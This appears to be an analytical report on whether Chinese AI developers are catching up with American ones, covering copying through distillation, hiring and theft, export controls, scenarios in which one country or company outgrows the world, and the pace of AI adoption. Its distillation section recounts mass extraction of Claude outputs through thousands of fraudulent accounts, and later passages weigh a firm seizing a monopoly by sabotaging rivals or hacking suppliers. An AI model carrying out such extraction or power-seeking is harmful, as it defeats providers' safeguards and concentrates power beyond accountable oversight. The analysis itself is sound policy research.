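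It is therefore hard to say whether China is catching up. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, without explaining the figure. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap had been 9 points in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its scoring between the two dates, so the gaps are not directly comparable.

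Unreleased models make all these estimates less certain. If an American company kept a model to itself for four months before release, a Chinese company did so for one, and their releases were six months apart, the Chinese company would actually be nine months behind. If the Chinese company held its model back longer than the American company did, the true lag would be shorter than six months. Comparing only public models can therefore miss part of the gap, as it would have in CAISI's July tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations, achieved 57 percent of the goals on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

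### How rivals copy

The easiest way to copy rivals' ideas is to read their published research. Chinese and American researchers belong to the same open scientific community, and Chan told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. He also pointed to original work in papers from Chinese companies, which American researchers recognize and can use. Even if a company publishes nothing, its product can show rivals that an idea works.

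Companies also acquire knowledge by hiring people who have it. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. Most of the talent therefore flows toward the United States, though a few well-placed returnees could bring a lot of knowledge back to China.

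Distillation has caused the most controversy. A company sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and any visible reasoning. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In June, it accused Alibaba of collecting a further 28.8 million in about six weeks (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026), using almost 25,000 accounts (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

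Several Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation, and Anthropic has an interest in emphasizing it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind, but cites an estimate that they should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for the claim that distillation closes about half the gap. Good engineering and published research could also explain part of the difference between the expected and reported lags, and Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

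Distillation may work better for some skills than others. The Decoder suggests that this difference may explain why Kimi K3 does much worse at hacking than at other tasks. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, so a company distilling their models cannot collect the answers it would need.

Open weights also let a country with no AI industry download Kimi or GLM and be only months behind the frontier, provided it has the chips to run them. A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over everyone, so open weights make it harder to hold. These models can also be cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 at the developers' advertised prices.

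Theft could erase a lead almost immediately. A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who stole it would have the original model rather than the imitation that distillation produces. The thief would still need chips to run the model and knowledge of the training methods to build a better one. Stolen methods take longer to exploit but remain useful for later models. None of the evaluations cited here links a Chinese model's performance to stolen weights, but this is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep it secret.

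### What slows them down

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back. Independent figures also show a large compute gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China. It also produces about 50 times as much, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines and the fastest memory from Chinese manufacturers.

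US policy on selling finished chips has been less consistent. In 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again within months. In January 2026, it approved sales of the much stronger H200. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. 80,000 Hours reports that they instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the limits, and rented restricted chips in foreign data centers. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia carrying suitcases full of hard drives that held their training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Smugglers also supplied chips, but rental was the largest channel.

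The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting chips. Tom's Hardware cites reports from November that data centers in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has delayed new models because it has fewer advanced chips. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with about 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The controls could therefore matter more in 2027 than they did when Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. But the controls also encourage those companies to switch to domestic chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do, and that would weaken the controls in the long run.

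The leaders can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October, and some companies hide their models' reasoning, which is valuable training material. The law offers less help, since US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale as of June (Osmonbekov, 2026). TweakTown (2026), a consumer technology site, reports that the US government has placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but gives few details. The surest defense is to keep the best model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this means giving up revenue that could pay for more chips.

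### Will copying speed up when progress does?

Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to lag behind AI-driven research, and he argues the same about reverse engineering. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, a rival's engineers might still need months to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, by which time it would be obsolete. There would also be fewer leaks, because AI systems in a data center would hold the secrets and few people would know enough to be worth recruiting as spies or hiring away.

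Davidson asks why AI should speed up invention more than copying. Copying is easier, because the copier can examine a working product. He doubts that spies and hackers account for more than a small part of today's copying. OpenAI probably revealed more by selling its reasoning model o1 and describing how well it worked. Companies would still want foreign customers during an intelligence explosion, and every sale would give rivals something to study.

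Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree partly because they imagine different rivals. Kokotajlo imagines a leader with superintelligence and followers who rely on human engineers or much weaker AI. Davidson assumed that the followers would have capable AI too, some of it rented from companies in the leading country. He accepts that a follower six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion might be unable to copy the leader's products in time. But followers' access to the leader's AI would depend on competition within the leading country. Two American companies a few weeks apart would each have reason to sell to foreign firms, including those that wanted to copy American products, while a single company with government backing could refuse. Today's short leads between American companies favor Davidson's view, unless a merger or government takeover puts one company in charge.

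When AI progress speeds up, a rival's lag would stay the same if copying takes a fixed number of months, but would shrink if copying speeds up as much as invention does. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 cannot show which is true, because the pace of progress barely changed.

How long Chinese companies take to match Mythos Preview will also be informative, because they could not query it freely. If they match it as quickly as they matched publicly sold models, selling access gives away less than Davidson thinks. A much longer delay would support his view that sales spread methods, but it would also show that a leader could slow its rivals by refusing to sell. To test Kokotajlo's point about secrets, AI companies would have to record which methods their AI systems discovered and which their staff discovered, then compare how soon rivals adopted each kind.

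The effects of the late 2026 restrictions are harder to tell apart, because Chinese companies lost rented chips and easy distillation at about the same time. Comparing companies might separate them. Zhipu has reportedly had to delay its models for lack of chips, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei hardware and is reportedly struggling with the new defenses against distillation. If companies with enough chips also fall further behind, the loss of access to American models is the more likely cause.

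## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country could in principle dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else until it produced nearly everything. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and describes his conclusions as speculative. Sytsma's RAND report explores a similar process with a mathematical model of two competing economies. Davidson and Sytsma both assume AI that can replace human workers almost completely. Economists who assume less complete replacement expect gains far too small to give one country most of the world's output.

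### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two of them grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size never changes. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and at equal growth rates it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern, provided it automates physical work as well as mental work. A country can already turn its output into machines, but it can't quickly turn it into more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce the output to pay for still more of them. The result might be superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate of growth itself rises over time. Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

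*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate equals *k* times its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and neither trades with the other or copies its technology. The ratio of the larger to the smaller is then 2(1 − *kt*) / (1 − 2*kt*).

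| *kt* | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. At *kt* = 0.5, the equation makes the larger economy infinitely large, so it can only describe growth before physical limits constrain it.

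The argument assumes that the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, a fixed number of years behind. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, the leader is 14 years ahead. If it keeps that lead when output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. The same reasoning applies to AI software, where a constant lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that copying can shorten the follower's delay.

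Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. One reason for doubt is that, as in AI research, any essential work AI can't do would limit how fast the whole economy could grow. Davidson thinks both AI labor and physical infrastructure could double within weeks at the limits of technology. His argument would hold with much slower growth, since one country could pull far ahead if its output doubled every couple of years. But no large economy on record has grown even that fast.

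### Trade and supply chains

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Davidson argues that when countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If every country had the same AI and the United States stopped trading, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

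Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output. He starts from Britain, whose share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The US economy is now one-third the size of the rest of the world's combined. If it became eight times as large, as Britain's share did, while the others stayed the same, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

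This comparison shows what an eightfold gain would do, but gives little reason to expect one, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very small share of world output. The United States would need a threefold gain on the rest of the world to reach half of world output. To do that within five years, it would have to grow by about 28 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent.

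A bloc of countries might not need faster growth to produce more than the rest of the world combined. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 percent of world output, though the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

Even a country that produced most of the world's output would still depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover its methods to make those chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

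Davidson's example assumes the break would hurt everyone equally. Suppose the United States had 60 percent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world lost only half. The two sides would then have equal output, and the United States would have given up its majority.

### Would the technology spread?

Davidson finds it hardest to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader's AI, and the robots and factories that AI designs. Countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that others had already developed.

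He expects the technology to spread unless someone makes a great effort to stop it, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by advising a German manufacturer on how to build robots with the machines it already has. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could charge much more, but the factories would still be in Germany.

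A US government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many such sales. The ban would make Americans poorer, but it would hold other countries back even more, so the US share of world output would rise. It would also give Chinese AI companies an opening. Davidson doubts that a democracy would impose such a ban on other democracies. He can imagine one if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He considers the second more likely.

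Kokotajlo, who expects copying to lag far behind AI-driven invention, replied that even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He conceded that the example didn't quite work because the United States has so much more compute that it would catch up quickly. He also compared American-owned robot factories in Germany to the mines and railroads that Europeans built in their colonies, which did little to make the colonies powerful. Davidson granted that the comparison was chilling but pointed out that Germany could tax the factories.

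By the end of their exchange, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Improvements in AI software will eventually run out, and countries that are behind will then catch up in AI. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the world if it controlled more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of that point. But he doubted that robots and factories would be doubling at least every three months that soon. Kokotajlo expected industry to start growing rapidly while the software was still improving. Neither had evidence to settle this, because no industry has ever multiplied this way.

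### Would allies go along?

If a bloc outgrew everyone else, some of its members could later do the same to the others. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might take the risk anyway. Some would accept it, as people who stage coups do, and AI might make it possible to enforce a promise never to split the bloc. He puts more weight on shared ideology, which could unite democracies against authoritarian states without giving any of them a reason to turn on the others. If a single country outgrew the rest of the world, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

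Ideology alone may not reassure America's allies. The United States accounts for about half of the output of Davidson's democratic bloc, so with a little extra growth it could outgrow its partners too. They would have good reason to demand access to American AI before joining the bloc, which would spread the technology further.

### Resources in space

Davidson's second route to dominance is to seize resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could produce vastly more than everyone else. However, a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of these resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake. This route would make one country dominant only if a modest head start let that country take nearly all of the resources, and Davidson leaves open whether it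 would.

Claiming territory in space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Once technology reaches its limits, followers can catch up with a leader that produces 90 percent of world output, unless that leader has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system. This matters for the very long run, but it gives no country a route to dominance within five years.

Outgrowing nuclear-armed rivals also would not give a country control over them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this point.

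### Could a single company do it?

A company would need two things to outgrow the world, the first being a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors, then protect it by buying up most of the world's compute, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging rivals. By Davidson's reasoning, it would then control nearly all of the world's mental labor, because AI would do far more of that labor than people.

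The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion. No company could buy half of that, so it would have to start with a smaller stock that could build copies of itself. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion.

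Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would take more than eight years to become $400 trillion. He later decided to judge the company by its abilities at the end of a software intelligence explosion, when its AI would be far better than the first AGI. He then thought success was more plausible, though he would still bet against it. The most plausible case he could find had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at about a month and then shortened. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months, or 4 percent of the world's capital.

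Other companies could also hold out for a share of the gains. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps many of its secrets in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. ASML could also wait a few months and sell to the runner-up.

A company has one advantage over a country, since its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But its government could tax it, break it up or take it over. None of today's leaders is close to a monopoly. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so the scenario would have to start with a much larger lead than any of them has now.

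### RAND's model of a widening gap

In Davidson's equation, a larger economy grows faster by assumption. Sytsma instead examines how a lead in AI might cause a growing gap in income, and what might stop it. He models a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in the quality of their AI. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in the chips, data centers and energy available to run it. Each gap is measured in natural logarithms, so 0 means that the two are equal and 4.6 means that the leader has 100 times as much.

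These gaps determine the income gap, *y*. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to higher productivity, then *y* = *x* + *z*. The three gaps change over time as follows:

| Gap | Change per year | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λ₁*x* + β × min(*z*, *h*) | a head start, plus the gap's own tendency to grow or shrink, plus what the leader learns from wider use |
| Deployment | ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × max(*z* − *h*, 0) | a head start, plus the extra use that better technology allows, plus the gap's own tendency, minus a penalty if the leader lacks the hardware |
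| Hardware | ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h* | a head start, plus hardware paid for by higher income, plus the gap's own tendency |

The head starts fade after 3 to 24 months, and the outcome then depends on the other terms. A negative λ means the gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. At λ₁ = −0.14, half of the technology gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ₁ means a technology gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

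When hardware is plentiful and investment is fast, the gaps close if two conditions hold:

- λ₁ + λ₂ < 0, so that the gaps tend to shrink overall;
- λ₁λ₂ > βρ, so that catching up is stronger than the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology encourages wider use.

Sytsma gives an example with λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.15, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4. Each gap would close on its own, but βρ (0.08) is larger than λ₁λ₂ (0.0225), so with plentiful hardware the two gaps would widen each other. He calls this loop a development flywheel.

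A shortage of hardware can change the outcome. The leader then can't use its AI more widely until it gets more chips, and the main condition for the gaps to close becomes λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ. In the example, λ₃ = −0.15 and μ = 0.05, so the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, and the gaps shrink very slowly. But if the leader put more of its income into hardware, or learned more from using it, the inequality could reverse. Hardware would then protect the leader's position, because the follower would be too poor to buy as much.

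### What the 4,000 runs show

Because there is little evidence for most of these quantities, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment was fast or slow. Averaged over all these cases, the results after 20 years were:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model tends toward equality | 21% |
| The model tends toward divergence, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
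| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent 10 percent of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. The share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap ranged from 39 percent, with a short head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a long head start and fast investment. The share that tended toward equality hardly changed across these settings.

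In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A country could therefore have what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage for two decades without becoming noticeably dominant.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap, though Sytsma reports that some took as little as three. The median for the other 82 runs was about 14.5 years. Hardware moats accounted for 80 of them. Development flywheels accounted for only two, because leaders that expanded rapidly usually ran short of hardware.

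Most of the divergence in the simulations follows directly from the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so it would be a mistake to read these shares as probabilities. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. The range for λ₂ was entirely negative, so when λ₁ is positive, λ₁λ₂ is negative and can't exceed βρ, which is never below zero. The gaps then diverge whatever the other values are, and a similar result holds when hardware is scarce.

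About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or between 5 and 6 percent. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance would put the chance of a 100-fold gap within 20 years at about 20 percent instead of 51 percent. At a 5 percent chance of an explosion, the figure would be about 9 percent. These figures also assume that AGI has arrived and can do any human job.

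The upper limit of 0.50 is doubtful as well, because Sytsma seems to have confused a steady advantage with an accelerating one. He assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the gain would remain with the leader. Under these assumptions, the leader pulls away at a steady rate of about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale. But the model multiplies λ₁ by the gap, so the rate rises as the gap grows. With λ₁ = 0.5, the leader's technology would pull away at 0.5 a year when it was 2.7 times ahead, and at 2.3 a year when it was 100 times ahead.

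The model also holds λ₁ constant for 20 years, although a real intelligence explosion would widen the gap only until the follower automated its own research. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become large but not grow without limit. The history of copying suggests that catching up often does become easier. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, which might help the follower or add to the leader's income.

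The hardware moat was rare in the simulations, but it is the more useful finding because the quantities it depends on are easier to observe. Governments can track how much AI income goes into new data centers and how much companies learn from running AI on a large scale.

### Could the follower break the loop?

Sytsma tested two ways for the follower to respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, which slows its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell its AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules in other countries. He applied them only to runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, and counted how many no longer reached it by year 20.

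| Follower's response | Avoided with an intelligence explosion | Avoided without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works better because it disrupts several parts of the loop at once. With an intelligence explosion, even strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average in the runs where the gap still occurred. Without one, the delay was almost seven years. The last column is based on only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little.

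Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results for intelligence explosions fit this. Strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower started early, but much less often if it waited. But in the other runs, strong denial was three times as effective as weak denial at a fivefold gap, and starting it earlier made little difference.

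A follower could use full-stack denial only if it controlled something the leader needed. Today's US chip controls work in the opposite direction, with the leader restricting the follower. Sytsma warns that the controls may not preserve the American lead, because China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale. If hardware and deployment matter more than having the best model, China could gain the advantage even with slightly weaker models.

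### The White House on a second Great Divergence

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. It compares groups of countries, while Davidson's argument is about a single country. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) describes the paper's main purpose as documenting the divide between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. That divide could grow for decades without making any one country dominant.

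The economists also leave AGI largely outside their analysis. They collect estimates of how much AI short of AGI could add to output, most of them over about ten years. The lowest, from economist Daron Acemoglu, is about 1 to 1.6 percent for the United States. Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent worldwide, and a study by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimates 20 to 45 percent for the United States. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that the information technology revolution added about 14 percent to US output.

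The Council of Economic Advisers argues that the lowest estimates seem to be ruled out because AI investment alone raised output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence, because building a data center raises output while construction lasts, whereas Acemoglu's estimate concerns what AI will have added after ten years. A building boom could end without having made workers much more productive.

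The United States would not become as dominant as Davidson imagines under any of these estimates. If AI raised US output by 45 percent in ten years, the highest of these estimates, and didn't raise any other country's output, the US share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent. In practice it would rise less, because other countries would use AI too.

The paper also cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI that can do every human job leads to growth of at least 45 percent a year. The other figures in the same table are total gains, not annual growth. If the United States alone grew at 45 percent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, it would produce half of the world's output in a little over three years.

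## How fast does better AI become economic output?

Growth of 45 percent a year would require firms to put new AI systems to work almost as fast as AI companies release them. So far, firms, governments and armed forces have adopted available AI capabilities much more slowly. About a quarter of American firms used AI in the autumn of 2026, and few executives report that it has changed how much their companies produce. A country with better models than its rival will gain little income from them until its firms learn to use them.

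### Why adoption takes longer than invention

A company can often use a new model on the day it comes out, but to profit from it, the company usually has to connect it to its own data, train its staff and rearrange their work. Economists call this complementary investment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that heavy spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganized their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

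The law can also delay adoption. A hospital may need a regulator's approval before AI can choose treatments, and its managers will want to know who pays if the AI chooses badly. These obstacles slow some uses much more than others. In early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Much of this use may be paperwork. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, lists writing, document analysis and information search as the most common uses of generative AI across the economy.

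Even after a company has reorganized, the tasks AI can't do may slow the rest of its work, as they may in AI research. A law firm whose AI drafts contracts in seconds can close deals only as fast as its lawyers check the contracts and its clients agree to them.

### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy faster than their rivals do. He rejects the more common "leading sectors" theory, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains as the view that a country becomes a great power by inventing new technologies first and dominating a few industries. Ding finds that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity,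 chemicals and automobiles, the industries that many accounts credit with making the United States the world's leading economy.

If Ding is right, a country must adopt AI widely as well as build the best models, and its rise would take as long as adoption does. Electricity took decades to adopt. But his theory doesn't rule out dominance by a country that leads in both invention and adoption. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If so, the American lead in models would add to its existing advantage in adoption.

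The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. In a talk based on the paper, Narayanan separated the process into four stages:

1. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor.
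3. Early adopters try the products, for example by making simple apps.
4. Adaptation changes how people and organizations work.

AI companies control the first stage and much of the second, while the last two depend on their customers. Most of the evidence that American models lead Chinese ones by several months comes from tests of the first stage. Narayanan points out that these tests don't measure whether products built on the models are useful.

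*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. A more specific objection is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent might rewrite the old software that keeps a company from using AI, prepare the documents a regulator needs and check the work of other agents. Entrepreneurs could also build companies around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

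This objection is strongest for AGI, which by definition could do nearly all of the mental work of adoption. It is weaker where managers have to give the AI access to their systems, regulators have to approve its use or somebody has to install machines. Software developers started using AI early and their work is mostly not physical, so if AI can speed up its own adoption, the effect should appear in software first.

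### The evidence from software

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 ten months after it, or 2.09 times as many.

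AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same month to account for changes that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate was that output rose by a factor of 1.46. The gain grew over time, and one of their analyses put it at about 1.5 times after three months of AI use and 2 times after nine.

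Few companies would find adoption as easy as this one, which gave its engineers unlimited access to commercial AI tools and already encouraged them to experiment. Even so, output with AI rose by only 12 percent in older projects, too little to distinguish from no effect, compared with 44 percent in projects started since 2022. Most large firms depend on old software, so their gains may be closer to the lower figure.

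The company's experience is also some evidence that AI can remove obstacles to its own use. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and reviewers could not keep up, so the company used AI for more of the reviewing. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterward, though this measure of quality would miss many defects.

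More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

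| Measure of output | Change after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human work in the next is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human work, and at high values code could replace that work. Suppose code and human work count equally in a single stage, and human work stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. A better model would then add very little unless it could also do the human work.

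Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces the study covers, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not increase. Either the extra apps were poor or customers needed more time to find them.

These marketplaces leave out software that companies build for themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey worked for organizations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI tools let them build it in-house. Releases and app downloads therefore understate what AI has contributed, though nobody knows by how much.

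### How many firms use AI, and what they gain

The Census Bureau has the most representative data on American firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The share that had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 25.0 percent by November 1. In October, an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The latest figures may therefore not be fully comparable with earlier ones, but the new wording had little visible effect, with the share at 24.6 percent just before the change and 24.2 percent just after. An earlier change matters more, because until November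 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which gave much lower figures.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 percent of firms planned in early 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption was at about that level by the end of June. The following winter, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reported an expected rate of 22 percent within six months, almost exactly the July result. More recently, adoption has run slightly ahead of plans. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of firms surveyed up to May expected to be using AI six months later. The gradual increase looks more like firms carrying out plans than suddenly rushing to adopt AI.

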